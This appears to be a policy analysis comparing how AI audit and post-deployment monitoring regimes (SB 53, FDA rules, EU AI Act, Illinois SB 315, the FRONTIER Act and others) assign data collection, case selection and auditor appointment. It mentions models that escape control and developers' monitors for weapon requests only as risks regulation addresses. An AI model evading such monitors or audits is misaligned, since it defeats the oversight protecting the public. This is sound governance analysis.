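California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

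The law does not require an auditor. The developer chooses what to examine, collects the evidence and writes the reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same reliance on developers' own assessments in New York's law and parts of the EU AI Act.

Under SB 53, California can punish a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be careful. But the state can act only if someone discovers that the statement is false, and the law doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check.

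### In force: American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has supervised products after sale for much longer than any AI regulator. It has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for tumours in scans. Its rules usually do not cover general chatbots, even when parents ask them about medicine, because the developers do not sell them as medical devices.

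Medical device manufacturers do most of the monitoring. They must keep complaint files and tell the FDA within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. They have five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices after sale.

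Two features of FDA oversight would be useful in AI audits generally. Hospitals must report deaths directly to the FDA, so the regulator has evidence that the manufacturer does not control. FDA staff also inspect manufacturers and can read their complaint files. Until February 2026, the FDA's inspection guide included tables showing inspectors how many records to sample for a given level of statistical confidence.

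The regulator's staff can therefore select cases themselves, without the company having to hire an auditor. But complaint files contain only cases that someone flagged, so an inspector who samples them will not find a tumour that a scan-reading program missed and nobody noticed.

For updates, the FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Inspectors can later compare the changes the manufacturer made with the ones described in the plan.

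How to measure these devices' performance in use is less settled. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for advice on this, including how to detect drift.

### Not yet in effect: post-market monitoring in the EU

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act cover high-risk systems. They will have practical effect only from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, the same postponed dates as for the logging duties. In general, a system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

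Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act. The data may come from organisations that use the system or from other sources. The developer must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documents.

Under Article 72, the provider monitors its own system, so the monitoring is not an independent audit. A company that sells loan-scoring software to 40 banks, for example, decides which data to request from them, which loans to examine and how large a rise in errors matters. If it concludes that the software still complies, Article 72 does not require anyone else to repeat the analysis or publish the result, though authorities can ask for the documents.

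Outside bodies check a few developers. Some developers of biometric systems, for example, must have an authorised organisation assess their quality management, including their procedures for post-market monitoring, and then audit it periodically. These auditors mainly check whether the company has a sound procedure and follows it. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer assesses itself.

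Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

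The developer must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule protects evidence that an auditor would need, but only once the developer has recognised an incident. If a loan program wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, there may be no single event that looks like an incident.

### Not yet in effect: New York and Illinois

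New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Neither law requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's yearly audit as having no equivalent in either state.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue exceeded $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it complied with the Act's main section on safety. A developer that first meets the thresholds later has 90 days.

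The Act sets these conditions for the auditor:

- Independence: neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- Competence: the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Method: the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
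- Access: the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions.

These conditions leave the developer with several of the powers that distort audits: it chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year. The section does not limit how many years a firm may stay or expressly bar it from selling advice to the developer. A lawyer might argue that a large consulting contract is a "financial interest", a term missing from the Act's list of definitions.

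The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for model weights or instructions for making a weapon, but they would seriously hinder an auditor who needed to compare thousands of records.

A larger problem is that the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so much of the audit is checking whether a company kept its own promises. Suppose one developer promises that a person will review every flagged request for help with a biological weapon within a day, while another promises only to "monitor for misuse". The auditor can test the first promise against dated records, but the second developer can pass with a much weaker system.

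The audit also concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime by the model itself, or a model that escapes control. The assistant's 1,000 wrong doses a month would not count, even if together they injured more than 50 children.

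The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material breaches, the developer's internal controls, the audit method and the information reviewed. It must also disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor drew a sample, though the Act does not prescribe the sample's size or how to draw it.

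The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and the Act's access clause gives them no right to see the redacted material. Illinois therefore entitles its officials to see less than Anthropic showed METR, which saw the full risk reports before Anthropic removed passages.

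According to Hunton (2026), the penalty for failing to commission an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a developer at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

California has also passed laws on outside AI auditors, but it does not yet require developers to use them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after signing, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

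### Promised: the White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on safety. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies committed to internal controls, internal safety teams, work with independent auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it nonbinding.

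On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety".
- By the same day, it will announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
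- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same day, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

Because of the order of these dates, an auditor hired on the last day of December might have no minimum standards to audit against for a month. The wording also suggests monitoring more than an audit. The dates do not determine who selects the cases, whether the auditor can see logs of public use, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report.

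Before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that objected to relying on voluntary promises. The coalition welcomed the companies' recent commitments but argued that the companies decide how far those commitments go. It called for mandatory, independent audits and wanted the government to set the standards.

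NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with developers that allow it to assess models before and after deployment. Government staff, rather than a hired auditor, carry out these assessments, but they too need the developers' agreement.

### Proposed: three bills in Congress

Congress has three main proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would evaluate the models.

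The most detailed audit provisions are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require a yearly audit, closely resembling the one in Illinois, of whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The bill would give auditors broader access than Illinois does, covering records, staff and systems as well as "materials".

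Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also face a second kind of review. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The organisation could therefore fail a framework for being too weak, even if the company had followed it.

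The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The official procedure would therefore give the developer no chance to negotiate a softer draft before the government saw it. The verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access, and a senior person would certify that the report left out nothing material.

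The bill's standard would be difficult to apply. It requires enough risk mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can count the flagged requests that nobody reviewed, but there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July version would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits. An outline dated 19 November would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

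Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Those evaluators would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, except that the developer would not choose them. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

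Approval before release can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does not show how the model behaves afterwards. FRONTIER's continuing assessments are closer to a post-deployment audit, and they would cover a developer's internal use of its models.

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November, experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

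### Should licensed verifiers compete?

The idea behind these verification organisations comes largely from two proposals. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who also advised on California's recommendations, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a version in 2023. Fathom, a nonprofit, later developed a similar one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises the common design:

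1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses private organisations to verify whether developers meet them.
3. Developers that choose to take part must obtain certification from a licensed organisation, and in return receive some protection from lawsuits.

A regulator might limit the assistant to one wrong dose in 100,000 conversations about medicine and leave verifiers to work out how to draw the sample, recognise a wrong dose and detect a change. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new regulation, and a firm with a cheaper or more accurate method could win business from the others.

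Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build such a market. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has also argued that separate verifiers could separate factual questions about safety from political decisions about what to do. Scholl doubts this would work, because evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

Scholl mainly objects that verifiers would compete to be lenient. A developer that disliked one verifier's judgement could hire another, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies were government-certified too. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects verifiers to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. Customers may not object, because the harm from an unsafe model can fall on people who never bought it.

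One reply is that a lenient verifier would risk its licence, and so its whole business, to please one client. Under the July text of FRONTIER, the government could revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. The verifier would have a defence if it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

That threat is weaker when failures are rarer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year is 1% with careful verification and 2% with lenient verification. Over ten years, the careful firm would have a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe and the lenient firm would have an 82% chance, so a regulator that waited for disasters could hardly tell them apart.

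FRONTIER includes checks on verifiers that do not depend on a disaster occurring. The government would approve a verifier's methods before licensing it, and could revoke the licence if the verifier departed from them in a way that seriously weakened its work. These checks could prevent the crudest leniency, but a verifier could still follow an approved plan and resolve every doubtful case in the client's favour.

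Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing friendly ones. Scholl acknowledges that others have suggested this for credit ratings, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. The experiment in Gujarat, which combined random assignment with a bonus for accuracy, suggests a way to keep some of that competition. A regulator could recheck a sample of verifiers' cases and give more assignments to the firms whose verdicts were confirmed. Firms would then compete on accuracy, but only on questions where a second reviewer can establish the right answer.

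The government could also do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. It also warns that a requirement for government review is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with new models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the assessments, and it would need to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers and METR.

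Scholl's objection is strongest against a system in which developers opt in, choose their verifier and can replace it after a bad report. FRONTIER would address part of the objection by requiring reviews and direct reports to the government. But the bill as introduced would still have each developer hire its own verifier, so it would keep the incentive that worries Scholl most.

### Can any auditor draw cases from a complete log?

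The table compares the main regimes. For FRONTIER, it uses the July text.

| Regime | Status | Who collects the data | Who selects the cases | Who appoints the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform audits | In force | Platform | Auditor | Platform | Commission; public, with redactions |
| EU general-purpose models | In force | Developer | Developer; outside evaluators design new tests | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | AI Office; at most a summary for the public |
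| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Developer | No auditor | State and public see the developer's own reports |
| FDA rules for devices | In force | Manufacturer and hospitals | Manufacturer; FDA inspectors | FDA sends its own staff | FDA; public sees incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Company | Not stated | Company | Not stated |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developer | Developer | No auditor | State and public see the developer's own reports |
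| EU high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Developer | Developer | Usually no auditor | Authorities, on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2028 | Developer | Not stated | Developer | State and public, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Developer | Not stated | Developer, from licensed firms if it is very large | Commerce Department; public, with redactions |

None of these regimes clearly gives an independent auditor the right to draw cases at random from a complete log of an AI system's use. The EU's platform audits come closest, because the auditor chooses the sample and has a right to all relevant data, but they cover only the largest platforms and search engines.

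The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to keep logs and, under Article 21, to show them to a public authority that gives reasons for its request. Article 21 gives independent auditors no access. It also covers only the logs that the developer controls, so an authority would have to ask a bank separately for the records it keeps of its own loan decisions.

The Illinois and FRONTIER texts would give auditors a general right of access to what is "reasonably necessary". If a developer promises in its framework that a monitor checks every conversation for attempts to build a weapon, an auditor has a good argument for seeing both flagged and unflagged conversations. The developer could reply that test results and a description of the monitor are enough, and neither text's access clause settles which of them is right.

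The Illinois Act requires developers to keep the full audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but its audit provisions don't say how long developers must keep the conversations on which the audit is based. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days could give an auditor everything it still had and have no record of the other eleven months of the year.
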